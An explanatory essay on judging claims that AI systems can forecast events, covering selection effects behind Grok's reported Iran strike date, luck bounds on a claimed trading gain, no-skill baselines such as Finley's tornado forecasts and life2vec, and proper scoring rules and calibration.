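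Developers who used strict cutoffs have also done well in live tests, which suggests that their backtests measured some real skill. But developers who never ran a backtest have done well too, so a good live result doesn't show that a backtest was sound. An evaluator of a backtest should ask when the company released the model, who saved the web pages and when, and whether anyone chose the questions after learning the answers. If the developer can't answer, the score probably overstates the system's skill.

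## Count the attempts behind the reported success

Grok appears to have forecast the attack on Iran before it happened. The Jerusalem Post published its test of four chatbots on 25 February 2026, three days before the attack. The OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes the test and refers to the attack as a future possibility. But the forecast could still have been a lucky guess. The more guesses people made, including wrong ones that nobody mentioned afterwards, the more likely it is that one would be right by luck.

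### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that each attempt has a chance *p* of being right by luck, and so a chance 1 − *p* of being wrong. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the others, the chance that two are both wrong is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that all *N* are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*N*. In every other case at least one is right:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

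A guess with a 1% chance of success looks impressive when it comes true. But if ten people each independently make one such guess, the chance of at least one hit is about 10%. With a hundred people it is about 63%, and with five hundred a hit is almost certain.

The hard part is finding *N*, because a report of a success rarely mentions the other attempts. They can come from:

- Models. Someone can ask several chatbots and report the one that was right.
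- Prompts. A person who dislikes the first answer can reword the question or ask for something more specific.
- Repeated runs. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different date an hour later.
- Dates. When one date passes uneventfully, the forecaster can name another. According to Calcalistech, one account on Polymarket lost a bet on an earlier date for the attack on Iran, then bet $26,513 on 28 February and made over $174,000.
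- Questions. Someone who asks about fifty events can report the one that came out right.
- Entries. A developer can enter several versions of a bot on a public leaderboard such as ForecastBench and advertise the best.
- Other people trying the same thing. They are often the largest group and the hardest to count, since they don't know about each other.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If ten runs of one model all return the same date, they count as one attempt. When attempts are spread across different answers, the chance that at least one is right is higher than the formula predicts. If fourteen people each pick a different day of a fortnight and the event happens in that fortnight, one of them is certain to be right, but the formula gives a 65% chance.

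If the number of attempts is unknown, an evaluator can calculate how many would make luck a reasonable explanation. For a 1-in-14 guess, ten independent attempts make at least one hit more likely than not. Ten is very few attempts at predicting a possible war that people all over the world were following.

### Every answer in the Iran test

Besides pressing each chatbot for an exact day, The Jerusalem Post ran some of them again in more powerful modes.

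| Chatbot | First answer | Later answers | Days named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February, depending on talks in Geneva | 28 February again, possibly slipping to early March | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, with a "danger window" up to 6 March | 3 March, US time | 1 and 3 March |
| Gemini | No date, only a calendar of diplomatic triggers | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March | 4, 5 and 6 March |
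| Claude | Refused, because any date would be made up | Early to mid-March, then the weekend of 7–8 March | 7 and 8 March |

Between them, the chatbots named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. The missing day, 2 March, fell inside ChatGPT's danger window and might have passed for a hit anyway. If the attack had come on the night of 5 March, people would have credited Gemini with predicting the war and marvelled that it had even predicted a night attack.

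Suppose the attack was certain to come within two weeks of the article, and each of the 14 days was equally likely. Some of the four chatbots named several days, and none of their answers overlapped, so together they covered eight of the 14 days. That gave a 57% chance of at least one hit, compared with about 26%, or 1 − (13/14)⁴, if each had made one independent guess. If the attack was certain to come in the nine days from 28 February, the chance rises to eight in nine, or 89%.

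The attack was not certain to come so soon. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied prices on Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline, so its price is roughly the traders' estimate of the probability. A week before the attack, a contract on a US strike by 28 February cost $0.20, and one on a strike by 31 March cost $0.63. If the daily risk was constant between the deadlines, these prices imply about a 2% chance of a strike on 28 February itself, and about 15% for the eight named days together. So one of the chatbots was likely to name the right date only if war was close. But if war had not been close, few people would have gone back to the article.

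Grok's date was not obvious to traders. The day before the attack, the 28 February contract had fallen to $0.07, which implies a probability of about 1 in 14. Traders had earlier expected a strike too soon. On 14 January, the contract on a strike by 31 January reached $0.78, but no strike came that month.

The four chatbots were also a tiny share of those guessing. Polymarket listed 63 different deadlines for a US strike in 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that people traded half a billion dollars there on when it would happen. Calcalistech reported that the 28 February contract alone accounted for about $90 million. Some of these people very likely asked a chatbot for a date, and nobody knows what answers they got.

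The Jerusalem Post published all four sets of answers before the attack, including the wrong ones. Most people who report a successful forecast can't show such a record. Grok's answer was singled out later, as the story spread. By the newspaper's own account, it spread fastest partly because Grok is closely tied to X, Musk's social network, where the people who share breaking news and screenshots already were. A correct answer from Claude might have received less attention.

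### What a selected success is worth

Evaluators can measure the strength of a report with a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of getting the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false:

P(report | skill) / P(report | no skill)

Multiplying this ratio by the odds you would have given before hearing the report gives your updated odds. Suppose a skilled system would name the right day half the time, which is generous, and an unskilled one would do so 1 time in 14. If someone announces in advance that they will ask one system once and report the answer either way, a hit has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ (1/14), or 7. A person who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being skilled, or odds of 1 to 9, would now give it odds of 7 to 9, or a chance of about 44%.

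Now suppose that people make *N* independent attempts and report a success if there is at least one. With *s* as the chance that a skilled attempt succeeds, the ratio becomes

[1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*] / [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

| Attempts | Chance of a report with skill | Chance of a report without skill | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 7.0 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% | 26% | 3.7 | 29% |
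| 10 | 99.9% | 52% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 10% |

Among a hundred attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed whether or not the systems have any skill, so even a completely accurate report of one success should hardly change anyone's mind.

Grok's admirers could fairly object that ChatGPT's mistakes are not Grok's fault. Because the newspaper published every answer, an evaluator can go further than the table and test the claims about Grok and about chatbots in general separately. For the claim that chatbots in general can name the day, counting one answer from each gives one hit and three misses. The likelihood ratio is [0.5 × 0.5³] / [(1/14) × (13/14)³], or about 1.1, so the test is almost no evidence for that claim. For a claim about Grok alone, the ratio is still 7. But hardly anyone had a reason to single out Grok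 before 28 February. If you would have been just as impressed by a hit from any of the four, you should have started with a low probability that Grok in particular could name the day, and a ratio of 7 doesn't raise a low probability very far. It would be easy to ask Grok for the dates of twenty more events and write down the answers.

### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

People tend to look back at forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After the financial crisis of 2008, journalists celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of failing to warn the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists later won their appeal. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that if people check forecasts only after catastrophes, a forecaster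 who always predicts catastrophe does well, while a careful one who gives most catastrophes a low probability looks incompetent.

They showed this with a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster could know and random noise that nobody could. The noise accounted for two thirds of the variance. One forecaster always forecast the knowable part. Another always forecast the long-run average, zero. A third, the "extremist", forecast the knowable part plus 2.5, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

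| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all 10,000 outcomes, the extremist was by far the worst, but on the largest 5% it was the best. Outcomes that large usually include a lot of upward noise, so an honest forecast is too low and an exaggerated one comes closer. The effect disappears when there is little noise, so it matters less when forecasting tomorrow's temperature than when forecasting the date of a war.

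A similar thing happens with real forecasts. Fan and colleagues compared two ways of using Polymarket prices to predict whether a geopolitical event would happen within seven days. One used the price of a single contract, and the other combined all the contracts with different deadlines for the same event. Both counted a probability of at least 50% as a warning. The single contract gave warning of 43.5% of the events that happened and the combined method only 18.8%, so the single contract looks better if you check only those events. But only 24.1% of the single contract's warnings came true, compared with 44.5% for the combined method, which also had a much better (lower) Brier score, 0.033 against 0.062.

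Forecasters can have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an extreme event. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if the event doesn't happen, nobody evaluates the forecast and the forecaster loses nothing, but if it does, the forecaster looks brilliant. Someone who posts a chatbot's prediction of war every week has the same incentive.

The solution is to select cases by what the forecaster predicted. For Grok, this would mean collecting every date it has given for an attack on any country and counting how many of those attacks happened on the predicted day. Lerch and colleagues find no problem with grouping cases by the forecast. A proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually believe, also works well if the evaluator applies it to every case.

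### Turning $35 into $2 million

Trading profits can be much stronger evidence than a correct guess, because an account balance includes losing bets as well as winning ones. A founder of Preseen, a forecasting startup, told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The details vary a little. The blog elsewhere describes the gain as 100,000-fold, but $2 million is about 57,000 times $35. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, which explains why he invested in Preseen, Agarwal (2026) gives the figure as roughly $1.9 million. He credits it to "Theo", the cofounder Theo Summer, before the company existed, and does not mention an AI in that sentence.

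If the prices were fair, a strategy had at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of multiplying its money 57,000-fold by luck. At fair prices, a contract with a 20% chance of paying $1 costs 20 cents. Someone who puts all their money into it will have five times as much one time in five and nothing otherwise, so on average they end up with what they started with. The same is true of any sequence of fair bets. A strategy with a better than 1-in-57,000 chance of a 57,000-fold gain would average more than the original stake, even if it lost everything in all other cases, which is impossible at fair prices.

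This limit is called *Ville's inequality*, after Jean Ville. It applies to the chance of reaching the target at any time, not just on a fixed day, so doubling up after losses or quitting while ahead cannot raise the chance above the limit. Fees make the odds worse. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives Ville's example of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and keeps betting until he has either won everything the casino has or, more probably, gone broke.

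*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) shows that the factor by which a trader multiplies the money at risk is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities implied by the trader's bets with those implied by the prices. By this measure, the Kalshi claim would have a likelihood ratio of 57,000, and Grok's date would have a ratio of 7.

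Selection could explain even a 57,000-fold gain. Fan and colleagues counted 3.17 million accounts on Polymarket by September 2026. If that many people each started with $35 and tried to reach $2 million by betting at fair prices, up to 55 would succeed by luck, and a startup founder with that record could be one of them. In practice few people bet like that, since success requires something like winning 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row. The full list of trades would help show whether the gain came from luck. A few enormous wins would suggest that it did, while thousands of modest gains in unrelated markets would be nearly impossible to explain that way.

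Smaller multiples are much easier to get by luck. *Why Almost Everyone Loses—Except a Few Sharks—on Prediction Markets* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes John Pederson, a former line cook who took out a loan to bet on Kalshi. He turned about $2,000 into nearly $8,000 on snowfall in Detroit, and then into $41,000 on sports, with a strategy that he had developed with the help of AI. This is a twentyfold gain, so at fair prices a trader has up to a 1-in-20 chance of it. Pederson then bet all of it that a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost. If he had told his story a day earlier, it would have been an AI success story. (The AI can't fairly take the blame for the last bet, which doesn't seem to have been part of the sports strategy.)

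A trader can also show a large multiple without having beaten the odds, most obviously by using many accounts. If a trader opened 100 accounts with $35 in each and reported only the best, the real stake would be $3,500 and the gain about 570-fold. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even in Polymarket's public records, one person can appear as several accounts.

Later deposits have a similar effect. Ville's inequality requires that traders never risk more than the money they started with, a condition Shafer states. If someone started with $35 but later paid in $20,000, the balance of $2 million would be only about 100 times the money they put at risk. For both problems, the evaluator should add up every deposit in every account the person controlled.

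The third possibility, speed, is harder to rule out, and here I mean speed in the ordinary sense of getting there first.

A bot that reads the news faster than other traders can profit by buying contracts before their prices adjust, without any special insight into what people will do next. Multiplying money 57,000-fold in seven months takes an average gain of about 5.3% a day, or about 550 gains of 2% if the trader can reinvest everything each time. The Astral Codex Ten post mentions that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. The founder told the blogger that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This sounds more like a bot that finds neglected prices quickly than one that predicts events far in advance, though it could be doing both.

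Prices can also be slightly unfair for long periods. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that people who bought unlikely outcomes on Polymarket lost money overall, although the result reversed when the analysis grouped related contracts into broader events and weighted those events equally. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that successful traders there tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tend to accept available prices. Traders can also profit from inside information. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) mentions a US soldier whom prosecutors charged with using non-public information to make over $400,000 betting on the capture of Venezuela's president.

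*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues of whether Polymarket traders were skilled or lucky. They kept the markets, sizes, prices and times of each account's trades, but chose at random whether the trader had bought or sold in each event, and repeated this 10,000 times. An account passed if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions. Only 3.14% of accounts passed, while another 29% had made money but could not be told apart from lucky traders. Among the biggest winners, 12% did better than chance, according to The Jerusalem Post.

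The skill of those who passed seems partly real, since 44% of them passed again on a separate set of events. For mutual fund managers, the figure is about 10%. But Nechepurenko notes that the test takes a trader's choice of markets and timing as given and can't show whether an advantage came from foresight or inside information. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) found that past profits do not necessarily persist, and Akey and colleagues found modest persistence from month to month that may only reflect which accounts kept trading.

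Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on the Kalshi claim. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, but Kalshi has never published detailed results for individual users, according to the Roosevelt Institute. In May 2026, Kalshi's data partner put the public tables of trades behind a $40,000 paywall. The winners the public hears about are a selected group. Kalshi's newsletter article *these two college students 100xed their initial investment* says the two were interviewed because they were "the exception to the rule". Kalshi has acknowledged that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make it.

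Preseen's backers have also been selective, although they have better evidence than most. Agarwal points to a bot that came third out of 1,283 in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. He does not mention the summer cup. Partway through that tournament, Astral Codex Ten had found a Preseen bot in about 40th place.

The founder could settle much of this by showing an evaluator his account statements, as Pederson did for the Wall Street Journal. The statements should cover every account and deposit, with the time of each trade, so that the evaluator can check how often the bot bought just after news broke. The founder would also need to show which trades the AI chose. If the records supported his claim, luck would be a poor explanation for the profit, but the evaluator would still need to work out how much of the profit came from forecasting.

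## Compare with a no-skill baseline and score the whole record

Even when an evaluator has a complete list of a system's forecasts, the percentage that were right means little without a *no-skill baseline* to compare it with. This is a forecast that anyone could make without special ability, such as the base rate or the current market price. The classic example is one man's tornado forecasts from 1884.

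### Finley's tornado forecasts

That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps marked each of 18 districts as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually twice a day. Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
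| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

Finley did have some skill. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a *hit rate* of 55%, whereas someone who never forecasts a tornado would have missed them all. Only 28% of his warnings were right, but tornadoes occurred in just 1.8% of all cases, so a tornado was about 15 times as likely as usual when he warned of one.

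A *skill score* combines these facts into one number, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts with no skill. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed one that same year. It is the hit rate minus the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley gave a warning:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Peirce interpreted this figure using a hypothetical forecaster who consults an infallible oracle on 52.3% of occasions and guesses at random on the rest. With the right rate of random warnings, this forecaster would on average produce the same table as Finley.

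The Heidke score measures how far a forecaster got from chance towards perfection. Someone who scattered 100 warnings at random would on average get 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct forecasts of no tornado, or about 2,655.6 correct in total. Finley got 2,708, so his score is

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36

Never forecasting a tornado scores 0 on both measures.

The scores differ because false alarms affect them differently. Suppose Finley had issued another 1,000 warnings, which caught 20 more tornadoes and added 980 false alarms. Only 4% of his warnings would have been right. His Peirce score would have risen to 0.56, but his Heidke score would have fallen to 0.05. Whether the extra warnings were an improvement depends on how people respond to them. The warnings may well be worth it if people just check that the cellar door opens, but not if every factory in the district shuts.

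Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that meets their three requirements for judging forecasts of rare, severe events. It is a reasonable choice when a miss can kill people, but less attractive for a system that flags people as likely criminals, because each false alarm harms someone. An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by publishing all four counts, so that anyone can compute the score they prefer.

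Publishing the counts also helps readers catch mistakes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from an Australian weather research centre, gives an odds ratio of about 45 for Finley's table but wrongly explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The table has 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so those odds were well below even. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado when one was forecast divided by the odds when none was forecast.

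The counts can be wrong if the records of what happened are incomplete. Finley acknowledged that his more than 800 reporting stations could not cover the whole territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The same problem can affect a system that predicts crime or drug use, since much of both goes unrecorded.

### What "78.8% accurate" meant for life2vec

A much more recent system shows how a respectable accuracy figure can mislead. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) described life2vec, an AI model that treats a person's life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. They gave it Danish records of jobs, income and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015, and it estimated whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years.

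Press coverage was enthusiastic. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate at predicting mortality, but also quoted several experts who doubted what the figure meant. Much of the other coverage was worse, and the researchers' Social Complexity Lab (2023) published an online FAQ to correct it, explaining that the model could not predict the day of anyone's death.

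More than 95% of people in this age group survived the four years, so an algorithm that always predicted survival would have been more than 95% accurate. To stop that from counting as success, the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two rates: the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted and the share of survivors that it correctly predicted. Always predicting survival gets 50%, and life2vec got 78.8%.

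This is a sensible way to compare models, but someone who hears "78.8% accurate" may think that a person the model flags has a 78.8% chance of dying. That would be roughly true only if half the population died.

Suppose that 5% of people die, the highest rate consistent with the FAQ, and that the model is right about 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who survive. Among 100,000 people:

| | Die | Survive | Total |
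|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts death | 3,940 | 20,140 | 24,080 |
| Model predicts survival | 1,060 | 74,860 | 75,920 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 24,080 people the model predicts will die, 3,940 do, or about 16%. If only 2% of the population die, that share falls to 7%.

The result depends somewhat on how the 78.8% divides between the two rates. The model might catch 70% of deaths and clear 87.6% of survivors, which fits the other published scores better. With a 5% death rate, 23% of the people it flags would then die, and with a 2% death rate, 10% would, so most of the people flagged would still survive.

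The model is still informative. In the table, about 1.4% of the people it doesn't flag die, so those it flags are nearly 12 times as likely to die. That could help in deciding whom to invite for a health check, but it would be a very poor basis for telling someone to prepare for death. The researchers state that nobody should use the model to judge specific individuals.

Life2vec also predicted who would leave Denmark, which is closer to predicting behaviour. The researchers report a balanced accuracy of 73% and an F1 score of 0.13 for this task. The F1 score combines the hit rate with the share of positive predictions that were right. For any hit rate above one half, a score of 0.13 means that only about 7% of the people flagged as emigrants in the test left.

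Beating a constant guess is a low bar, so an evaluator should also compare a new system with simpler methods that use the same data. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* does this for deaths:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict survival | 50.0% |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical model | 63.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 76.8% |
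| Recurrent neural network, an older design for sequences | 77.8% |
| life2vec | 78.8% |

By this measure, life2vec's new design improved on an older kind of neural network by just one percentage point. On the researchers' preferred measure, a correlation between predictions and outcomes, the gap was wider, with life2vec scoring 0.41 and the older network 0.37. Either way, most of the improvement over predictions from age and sex came from having detailed records and a fairly flexible model, but people who read a headline about the 78.8% would credit all of it to life2vec.

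The same checks apply to newer models. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that its model correctly predicted death as a person's next recorded event 29.8% of the time, against 10.3% for the next-best method. This is a large improvement over a real competitor, but the 29.8% appears to cover only people who did die, so an evaluator would also need to know how many people the model wrongly predicted would die.

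### Scoring probabilities

Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who has worked mostly on actuarial science, told Scientific American that actuaries give people a risk score rather than sorting them into "dead" and "not dead". Sorting people this way discards information that scoring the probabilities would keep, because a 51% risk and a 99% risk become the same prediction.

For a single forecast, the Brier score is (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For both scores, lower is better, and an evaluator averages over all the forecasts.

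| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

In practice, the Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme probabilities. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 99% from 100%, while under the logarithmic score a single wrong forecast made with complete certainty incurs an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset. The Brier score is the safer default, because one typing error can decide a tournament under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is useful if the difference between a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-10,000 risk matters.

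Both are proper scoring rules, so honesty gives the best expected score. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it doesn't, and the score is *q*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

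The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero if *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 100% adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.30. Reporting 50% adds (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25.

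Some plausible scores don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the evaluator uses the gap between the probability and the outcome without squaring it, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but 0.30 for reporting 100%. The forecaster does better by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%, which leaves the evaluator with overconfident forecasts.

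Proper scores also handle near ties sensibly. For example, Aaru's and Silver Bulletin's forecasts for the 2024 presidential election get similar Brier scores of 0.255 and 0.232.

The proof that a proper score rewards honest forecasts assumes that forecasters want the best score on average. If only the winner of a tournament gets a prize, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, because extreme forecasts are more likely to finish first, as well as last. This is a reason to be careful with claims based on a single first place, especially when hundreds of bots entered.

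### Calibration, resolution and skill

A forecaster has good *calibration* if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, anyone can be well calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day.

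That forecaster has no *resolution*, which is the ability to separate cases in which the event is more likely from those in which it is less likely. The Brier score reflects both qualities. If an evaluator groups together all the forecasts that state the same probability, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, *b*. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

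Finley's record shows how much calibration and resolution can differ. If his forecasts meant 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 0.019 (calibration error) − 0.003 (resolution) + 0.018 (uncertainty) = 0.034. Almost all the calibration error comes from warnings that claimed certainty and were right 28% of the time. If he had written 28% on every warning and 0.9% on every other forecast, the calibration error would have disappeared and the score would have been 0.015, even though he knew no more about tornadoes. He could not have known those exact figures beforehand, so in practice he would have done slightly worse.

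To find out whether 0.015 is good, an evaluator can use the *Brier skill score*:

1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Someone who always gave tornadoes a 1.8% chance would have scored 0.018, which looks much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Measured against the constant 1.8% forecast, the improved version of Finley's forecasts has a skill score of 0.14, and the original has −0.90. So an overconfident forecaster can do much worse than a constant guess despite having real knowledge.

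The baseline should be one that people could have used at the time. H. H. Clayton, a meteorologist who joined the argument over Finley, complained in 1889 that Gilbert took his base rate from the same period as the forecasts, and wanted one from earlier years. He also thought forecasts were valuable only if they did better than stating well-known facts about the local climate. An equivalent might be the average of the latest polls for an election, or this month's unemployment rate for a forecast of next month's.

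If people are already betting on an event, the market price is usually the baseline to beat. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested AI forecasters on 400 questions from late 2025, half of them from betting and forecasting sites. The results use the *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. On the questions from those sites, copying the market price scored 81.5. That is a Brier score of about 0.034, which would look impressive on its own.

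All the AI systems could use the market price too, but none of the four leading systems Kevin Murphy chose for comparison was significantly better than copying it. His own system was significantly better, scoring 85.2, but it had scored only 77.1 in an earlier test without the price. So it improved on the market's estimate but would have been a poor replacement for it. This was a backtest of systems from early 2026, and later ones may do better. If a developer reports only the Brier score of a system that can see the market price, readers can't tell how much of its accuracy came from the traders.

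### How forecasters can improve a score without skill

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate a probability, but it does nothing about which questions go into the average.

The easiest way to get a good Brier score is to answer easy questions. Someone who gives a 5% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events that do have a 5% chance of happening will score about 0.05 with no special knowledge. A brilliant forecaster who predicts close elections might get a worse score of 0.20. Kevin Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, so comparing averages from different question sets is nearly meaningless.

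Dropping misses also makes a forecaster's record look better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events and 80 of them happen. The Brier score for the full record is 0.16. If 10 of the 20 misses are removed, it improves to 0.107. Few people would delete misses so blatantly, but a developer can decide afterwards to exclude some because the questions were ambiguous or the bot had a technical fault that day. Both reasons may be true, but the developer should then check the successes just as carefully for the same problems.

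Forecasters can also make their calibration look better by adding easy forecasts. Suppose someone gave a 90% chance to each of ten events and only six happened. If they then give a 90% chance to each of 30 things that are certain to happen, such as the sun rising, 36 of the 40 forecasts come true. That is exactly 90%, so the calibration looks perfect. The average Brier score also improves, from 0.33 to 0.09, although the original forecasts are no better.

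A forecaster can even pass a calibration test without padding and without knowing anything about the events, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can make the forecasts badly calibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Choosing forecasts partly at random defeats the opponent, who can know the method and all the past forecasts but not the result of today's random choice.

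A simple version of the idea uses only round numbers such as 0%, 10% and 20%. The forecaster keeps a tally of how often it has rained after each one. If one number exactly matches its tally, the forecaster uses that number. If none does, it must have rained too often after 0% and too rarely after 100%, so there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, with too much rain after the lower one and too little after the higher one. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds chosen so that the expected errors balance whether or not it rains. In the long run, the forecasts become calibrated to within about the spacing of the numbers. The forecaster needs only this record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no other information about the weather.

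The theorem matters even if no AI developer runs this algorithm, because people often present a calibration chart as proof of insight, and good calibration alone cannot prove it. The chart is still useful for finding overconfidence. To show knowledge, the forecaster also needs resolution and a better Brier score than the baseline on questions that someone else chose.

The best remedy for most of these tricks is a fixed set of questions that the forecaster did not pick. It needs a *coverage rule* for unanswered questions. The organiser can disqualify anyone who skips more than a few, or fill each gap with the baseline forecast, so that skipping a question gives no advantage over the baseline. Leaving the gaps out of the average gives forecasters a reason to skip whatever looks hard. The organiser should also write down the rules for cancelling a question before anyone knows the outcome.

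If the forecasts already exist and nobody set the questions in advance, an evaluator can compare the forecaster with others on the questions they both answered. The forecasts need to come from about the same time, because someone who answers the day before an election has a large advantage over someone who answered months earlier. The other forecasters' skill also matters, since beating the average of a hundred careless bots shows little skill.

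When forecasters' question sets overlap only partly, a statistical *difficulty adjustment* can help compare them. It treats each score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question, estimates both from everyone's results, and removes the question's part. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, uses such an adjustment. The adjustment works less well if few forecasters answered a question, or if forecasters stick to subjects they know unusually well. A specialist may deserve a high score on Israeli politics, but the adjustment can't show how the same person would do on Brazilian inflation.

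### How many questions are enough

Even on a fair set of questions, a weaker forecaster will sometimes win by luck. The number of questions needed to make this unlikely depends on the average gap between the forecasters' scores and how much that gap varies from question to question.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 0.017 in Brier score between two forecasters, which is small but could separate a good one from a very good one. Both answer the same questions, and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other each time. Assume that these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual formula for the number of questions is

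*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 610

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.017. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many questions, or over 2,400. Detecting a huge difference of 0.1 would take only about 18.

Giving both forecasters the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because the questions' difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison. If the two answered separate sets, and each forecaster's own scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 (also assumed), each would need about 3,400 questions.

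The calculation helps assess FiveThirtyNine, a bot that its developers called superhuman after a backtest on 177 questions. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of that size has 80% power only for differences of about 0.032 or more. The bot initially trailed the human crowd by 0.005 and led by 0.002 after recalibration. Both differences are too small to show which was better, even without the problems with leakage. Danny Halawi's later test used 324 questions, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.023. The bot lost that test by 0.054, so luck probably doesn't explain the result.

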